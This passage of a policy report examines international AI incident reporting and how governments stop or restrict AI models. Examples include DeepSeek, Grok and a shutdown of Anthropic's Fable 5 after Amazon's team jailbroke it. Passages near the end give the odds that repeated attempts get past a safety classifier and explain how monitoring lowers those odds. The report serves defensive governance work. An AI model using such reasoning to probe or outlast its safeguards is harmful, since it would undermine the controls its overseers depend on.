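In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there, and no country has reported one. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so the treaty may not have applied. Still, the case shows that a state can go years without reporting a release that its neighbours have measured.

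### How the convention worked at Fukushima

Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, the same day an earthquake and tsunami struck it. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, other countries learned of the release only when a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant.

The information that followed was less satisfactory. In its 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA found that direct communication with Japan's official contact point was not fully effective at first. Communication improved after the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, went to Tokyo and the IAEA posted liaison officers there. Japan had the contact point the treaty required, but its staff were also dealing with a disaster at home.

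Foreign governments also gave different advice from Japan's. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States told its citizens within 80 kilometres to leave, an area 16 times as large. The IAEA found that governments had generally explained such differences poorly, causing confusion. In April, South Korea complained that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without consulting it. The convention had worked as a warning system, but it was never meant to produce a common response.

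Until September 2011, the IAEA mostly passed on what the affected country reported. Since then, its members have also expected it to analyse the information and say how an accident might develop. An AI network would need to provide similar analysis, because a small country that received a developer's technical notice might have nobody available to interpret it.

A duty to report AI incidents would be harder to enforce than the duty to report nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl, radiation detectors in Sweden made it impossible for the Soviet Union to stay silent, but no instrument can detect from abroad that a laboratory has lost control of a model. It may also be unclear who should report, because the developer, the computers and the victims can be in three different countries. A treaty could settle who reports by requiring any government that learns of the danger to do so, even if that produces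 duplicates.

### Preparing before the first crisis

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, discussed emergency planning with 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. It stresses that its recommendations drew notable support but not consensus. The group also found that many organisations have response plans that nobody has tested. Their staff may be untrained, or may have trained so long ago that the procedures are out of date.

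The first proposal is to agree on triggers. Chatham House recommends "red lines", such as an AI system helping to design a biological weapon, that would set off specific steps when crossed. The escalation test by Gomez and colleagues is a more detailed version. Governments would still have to decide what a trigger should do. The Future Society lists as an open question whether a company's disclosure should automatically lead to regulatory action or only add to the evidence. I think that in the first hours a trigger should automatically start a call and a joint test, but not a ban, because the first reports are often wrong.

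Governments could also write the legal text early. Chatham House points to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigerators. An American-led draft had existed for years before there was enough political support to adopt it. An AI agreement could settle the main duties now and include separate parts that governments could activate when needed, for example in response to a cyberattack or a biological threat.

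The nuclear treaty supports this proposal better than Kigali does because it followed a real emergency, the Chernobyl accident. Negotiators finished the text in four weeks in the summer of 1986, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. But those guidelines did not get the Soviet government to report the accident promptly that April. A draft saves time after a crisis has changed governments' minds, but it may not help during the crisis.

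Governments also need to practise their plans. The IAEA regularly sends test messages to see whether national contact points answer, and every few years it runs an exercise in which dozens of countries respond to an invented accident. Governments could run a similar test for AI within weeks by sending an unannounced message at 3 am and publishing how long each country took to reply. The Future Society recommends drills for both regulators and companies, and Chatham House proposes adding cross-border teams of technical experts from the safety institutes. It thinks allied countries should go first, because they already have agreements for sharing intelligence.

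### Secrecy, rivalry and other objections

An alert can expose how a government learned of a danger, or what its own systems can do. The nuclear convention partly addresses this by letting states mark information as confidential and exempting weapons accidents from the duty to report. A similar exception for military AI would make it easier for the major powers to join, but it would leave out some of the most dangerous systems. Companies also have secrets, and may fear that sharing details with competitors would break competition law. The Future Society proposes a legal exemption for safety information, along with trusted intermediaries that remove names before passing reports on.

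Rivalry is a harder problem. A government that admits its leading developer has lost control of a model reveals a weakness to its rivals, and perhaps an ability they did not know it had. It will probably do so only when staying silent looks worse, for instance when a rival is about to blame it for an attack. A contact line could still help clear up such dangerous misunderstandings, but routine warnings between rivals will be rare.

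Some governments fear losing sovereignty, as the United States showed when it rejected the WHO's amended health rules. The channels described here should not worry them, because no one can use these channels to give another country orders. A body that could stop a model everywhere would give them more reason to worry.

A government could also abuse alerts to hurt a foreign competitor. If it announced that a rival country's best model was unsafe, customers might leave before anyone had checked the claim. The network could reduce this risk by keeping a first alert confidential and asking for a test that others can repeat. Institutes in two countries without a leading developer of their own could then run the test. This would work well for a jailbreak and less well for evidence from an intelligence agency, which others may have to take on trust.

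Countries outside these groups have the strongest complaint. The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. Akinai notes that Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the October meeting of digital ministers only for the item on protecting young people online. They were absent when the ministers discussed AI security, although people in all five use the same models.

A small group of governments can decide faster and will keep some secrets, but it has little reason to withhold a warning from other countries. Under the nuclear convention, governments must notify the countries that an accident may affect, even those with no reactors or experts of their own. Chatham House also suggests regional crisis centres and shared laboratories for states that cannot afford to investigate an AI incident alone.

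### A call cannot compel a developer

A working contact line in June would still have left the decision to Washington, but Washington could have used it to send Amazon's report to London for a second test. British hospitals and banks could have had a few hours to prepare for losing the model, and allied governments might have known whether to look for the same weakness in other models.

In January, a hotline would have helped even less, because the images from Grok were already public. Indonesia could have called Washington, but the American government would have issued an order only if it wanted to and had a law that allowed it.

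A foreign government can also contact the developer directly. That may be enough if the company agrees about the danger, or if it has signed the Paris Call and wants to look reliable. If both the company and its home state refuse, the foreign government can only take measures in its own country.

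## How is an order to stop a model carried out in practice?

A government that acts alone against a foreign developer has to work through companies it can reach. A cloud company, an app store and an internet provider may all stand between the developer and a user, and each can cut off access in a different way. If the model is open-weight, the government may also have to work through the sites that host the weights. Other businesses may also have built the model into their own products, whether or not its weights are open.

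| Where to stop the model | Who controls it | How fast | How precisely | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Minutes to hours | By account, location or function | Copies on other people's computers |
| Cloud resellers | Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft | Hours | By customer or region | Other resellers |
| App stores | Apple and Google | Hours, once they agree | By country | Installed apps and the website |
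| Internet providers | The providers, if a law obliges them | Under an hour to days | A whole site in one country | Other routes to the site |
| Sites that host weights | Companies such as Hugging Face | Hours | One model, usually worldwide | Existing copies and other hosts |
| Products with the model inside | Each business | Hours to weeks | By product or use | Firms that get no warning or ignore it |

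### Switching off a hosted model

Software that uses a hosted model sends each request to the developer's computers, along with the model's name and a key that identifies the customer's account. To withdraw the model, the developer sets those computers to refuse any request that names it. The developer can also refuse only some requests, such as those from one account or country.

But a developer can sort users only by what it knows about them. The June order against Fable 5 depended on nationality, and Anthropic said it could not separate users that way in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. A Canadian engineer in Seattle and an American at the next desk look the same to the developer, especially if they share their employer's account. Blocking connections from abroad would have been much easier, but it would have missed foreigners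 inside the United States. Before writing an order that covers only some users, a regulator should therefore ask which groups the developer can identify.

Many customers get a model from a reseller such as GitHub, whose programming assistant, Copilot, offers models from several developers. On the day of the order, GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot and kept the other Claude models running (GitHub, 2026). *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services also lost Fable 5, and that sessions already running failed while new requests went to another model.

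The resellers followed quickly in June, but a regulator cannot assume they always will. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon runs the models in accounts that their developers cannot enter, so enforcing an order addressed only to a developer would need Amazon's cooperation. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models, and to look for indirect links, since a program set to use the newest model could call Fable 5 without naming it.

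### App stores and internet providers

Removing an app from a country's app stores stops new downloads there, but the app stays on phones that already have it, and anyone can still open the service in a browser. In product safety terms, this is a withdrawal without a recall. Google can delete apps from Android phones remotely, as it did with malicious apps in 2011, but there is no public sign that a regulator has asked it to delete a chatbot app this way.

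Internet providers can block a service without the developer's consent. Italian law gives them 30 minutes to block an illegal football stream after being notified. This leaves little time for checking, and in October 2024 the Italian system mistakenly blocked part of Google Drive for several hours.

A network block is also imprecise. Because the connection is encrypted, an internet provider can usually see which site a customer visits but not what the customer asks for there. It therefore cannot block a chatbot's image editing without also blocking its translation, as Malaysia's block on Grok showed. Determined users could still reach Grok by other routes, so the block was probably more effective at putting pressure on xAI than at keeping people off the chatbot.

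### DeepSeek: restricted apps and freely available weights

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Its chatbot ran on the company's own computers and stored users' data in China. Anyone could also download R1's weights, under a licence that allows almost any use. Within a week, the chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January, after a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, it gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from the stores and was not subject to EU data protection law, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) reports that the Garante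 called this reply entirely insufficient and, on 30 January, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

The order did not end the service. Italians who had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers, but Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante had no legal basis for demanding a block over privacy. Italian law provided for such blocks only in other areas, such as copyright and illegal betting. The association also did not include the country's largest providers.

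South Korea's regulator recommended that DeepSeek pause new downloads of its app but did not order it to. DeepSeek, which had just appointed a Korean agent and admitted paying too little attention to local law, stopped new downloads at 6 pm on 15 February (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended*, 2025). Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reported that about 1.2 million South Koreans had used DeepSeek on their phones in one week of January, and that the pause did not affect anyone who already had the app. The regulator could only advise existing users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days, once DeepSeek had accepted some of the regulator's recommendations (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

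Germany tried to block DeepSeek through the app stores. On 6 May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its app from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did not comply. The commissioner decided against a fine because it could not have been enforced in China, according to Matussek in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*. On 27 June, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

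Such a notice obliges a store to review an app, but not to remove it. Apple and Google both refused to block DeepSeek, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The office planned to file a complaint with them and, if that failed, perhaps go to dispute settlement. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether the two companies should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of such disputes. The worry is reasonable, because a store can easily see that an app displays illegal images but has no good way to judge how Chinese authorities use data. If a court or regulator issued a binding order, the stores would not have to make that judgement.

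Governments had more success with their own staff, whose devices they control. The Australian Government barred DeepSeek from its systems and devices on 4 February. In July, the Czech government gave its ministries 30 days to stop using DeepSeek's products. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025), also required operators of critical systems to include the threat in their risk analyses and respond to it. Both Czech measures exempted DeepSeek's open models if they ran locally and could not contact the company's servers.

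The exemption makes sense because regulators were mainly worried about data going to China. A hospital in Brno that runs R1 on its own computers sends nothing to Hangzhou, so the free weights were a safer way to use the model. If the danger had been R1's ability to write malicious software, restricting the app would have left most of that danger in place. The DeepSeek case is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to block a foreign service, but it hardly tests what regulators could do about dangerous weights.

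Italy's competition authority eventually won more cooperation from DeepSeek than the Garante did. In January 2026, it closed a separate investigation after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false answers and a version of its chatbot for Italy. The Italian warnings appear when a user connects from Italy or writes in Italian, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). An Italian in Paris who writes in English would not see them, a gap that would matter more for a ban. DeepSeek had 120 days to report on its progress and risked a fine of up to €10 million. The talks took months, which would be too slow for an emergency.

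### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are ordinary files, so a copy runs without connecting to the developer and has no remote off switch. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public message board. Meta asked Hugging Face and GitHub to take copies down, but people kept sharing others.

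The chance of recalling a downloadable model can disappear within hours. People were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 4,000 times an hour. Suppose each download goes to a different person, who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reposting the model after a ban. The chance that somebody reposts it is then about 10 per cent with 100 copies in circulation, and 98 per cent with 4,000, the number downloaded in an hour. Many downloads are automatic repeats, but even if only a tenth went to new people, the model would reach 4,000 copies in ten hours.

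Faults in the weights of a published model are hard to remove. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notes that personal data from training may stay in the model unless somebody deletes or retrains every copy. A developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it.

Regulators can still make a dangerous model harder to get and less useful. Removing it from the main hosts stops casual users. The full version of R1 takes up about 700 gigabytes and needs far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want to use it have to rent computers or go through a company that offers it as a service, and regulators can order those companies to stop. But a cloud company cannot easily see what a customer runs on a rented machine, and smaller versions of R1 fit on a laptop.

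A regulator can also require businesses that use the model commercially to stop using it, or to assess the danger and add safeguards, as the Czech agency did for critical systems.

The remaining option is to protect the likely targets. If a model is good at exploiting a flaw in hospital software, the regulator can privately tell the software's maker about it, then give hospitals a deadline for installing the fix. If a model helps people design dangerous viruses, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders more strictly. These measures reduce the harm without anyone finding any copies of the model. But they take days or weeks, and they do little against a model that writes convincing scams, because almost anyone could be the target.

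### Should somebody check the weights before release?

Emergency measures are so weak once the weights are public that there is a strong argument for checking an open-weight model before its release. The check has to cover what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI did this by training the model for biology and hacking, and concluded that even then it stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk. No test will catch everything. According to Anthropic, testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Amazon's team still found a way past them within three days.

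Defenders of open models reply that open models also make people safer. Independent researchers can examine them closely, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to anyone. No foreign government can switch them off. The American order had no effect on people running a downloaded model, and several allied leaders said afterwards that they wanted that kind of independence. Compulsory checks could also favour large companies that can afford them, and a check in one country does not stop a developer in another from publishing.

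The reply is convincing for a model whose abilities are already widely available, since blocking its release would prevent little harm. It is much weaker for the first open model that could, for example, guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because a hospital can be independent without that model. A check could focus on what a new model can do that models already available for download cannot. Developers could also offer a model as a hosted service for a few months, giving outsiders time to look for problems before the weights are released. Users would get their independence later, but a serious fault might appear while the developer could still correct it.

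### Losing a model overnight

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it went offline, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily. Those whose software switched automatically to the newest model were probably the most exposed. Anthropic's older models remained available. Losing a model that a hospital had used for two years could do far more harm.

A better guide to that harm is the faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. A hospital that lost an AI model would still have working computers, but if it used the model to summarise records or pick out urgent referrals, its staff would suddenly have to do that work by hand.

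An automatic replacement can also be dangerous. A hospital that tested its software with one model may start receiving answers from another without noticing. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check whether they need to validate a substitute before they switch. An error message is safer than an untested answer in a tool that calculates drug doses, but the older model is usually good enough for one that books appointments.

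When a model is stopped, cyber defenders lose a tool while attackers may keep theirs. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it in June, while anyone could still use Kimi K2.7. The government could probably have exempted some of these organisations on the first day, because Anthropic had chosen them.

Customers may have no right to compensation when a model is stopped. Most contracts let an AI provider suspend its service to comply with regulation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). The paper advises firms to plan for losing a model at 48 hours' notice or less. Regulators could require hospitals and power companies to keep a tested substitute. They could also write the order to give these users a few extra days, unless the model is a danger to them. Each exemption carries some risk, since a criminal who steals a hospital's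 account also gets its access to the model.

### Narrower steps than a shutdown

| Step | When it suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one function | The danger comes from a separate feature | X's limits on Grok's image editing | The function may survive in another app |
| Limit access to known users | The danger depends on who is using the model | Mythos 5's return on 26 June | The public loses access |
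| Go back to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 | The older version may share the danger |
| Add a filter | The danger comes from a known technique | Fable 5's new classifier | It also blocks harmless requests |
| Stop new downloads | The service is spreading quickly | DeepSeek in South Korea | Existing users keep it |
| Shut the model down | The danger is general, or nobody knows its extent | Fable 5 on 12 June | Everyone loses the model |

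A measure works only if it addresses the source of the danger. When X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, fewer people could make sexualised images, but the function was as harmful as before. X's later limits on editing photographs addressed the problem more directly. In June, customers who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. For the technique in Amazon's report, the shutdown therefore had much the same effect as reverting to an earlier version with the same danger.

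Filters need monitoring to be effective. Suppose that Anthropic's new classifier stops 99 per cent of attempts to use Amazon's technique, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try 100 times then has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent per account. Anthropic combines its filters with monitoring of this kind. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which reduces their privacy.

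The advantage of a total shutdown is speed. In June the shutdown took hours, while the narrower fix and the talks about it took more than two weeks. When the danger is serious and nobody knows its extent, a regulator can reasonably begin with a shutdown of a day or two and then move to a narrower step. In June, that could have meant restoring Mythos 5 to known organisations on the Monday, 11 days before it happened.

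Developers can make the narrower steps faster by building the controls in advance. A regulator could ask a developer to show, before any emergency, that it can switch off a single function, country or group of customers without disturbing the rest. The regulator should also ask the main resellers to take part, since a control that works only on the developer's own service would leave the resellers' customers with the full model.
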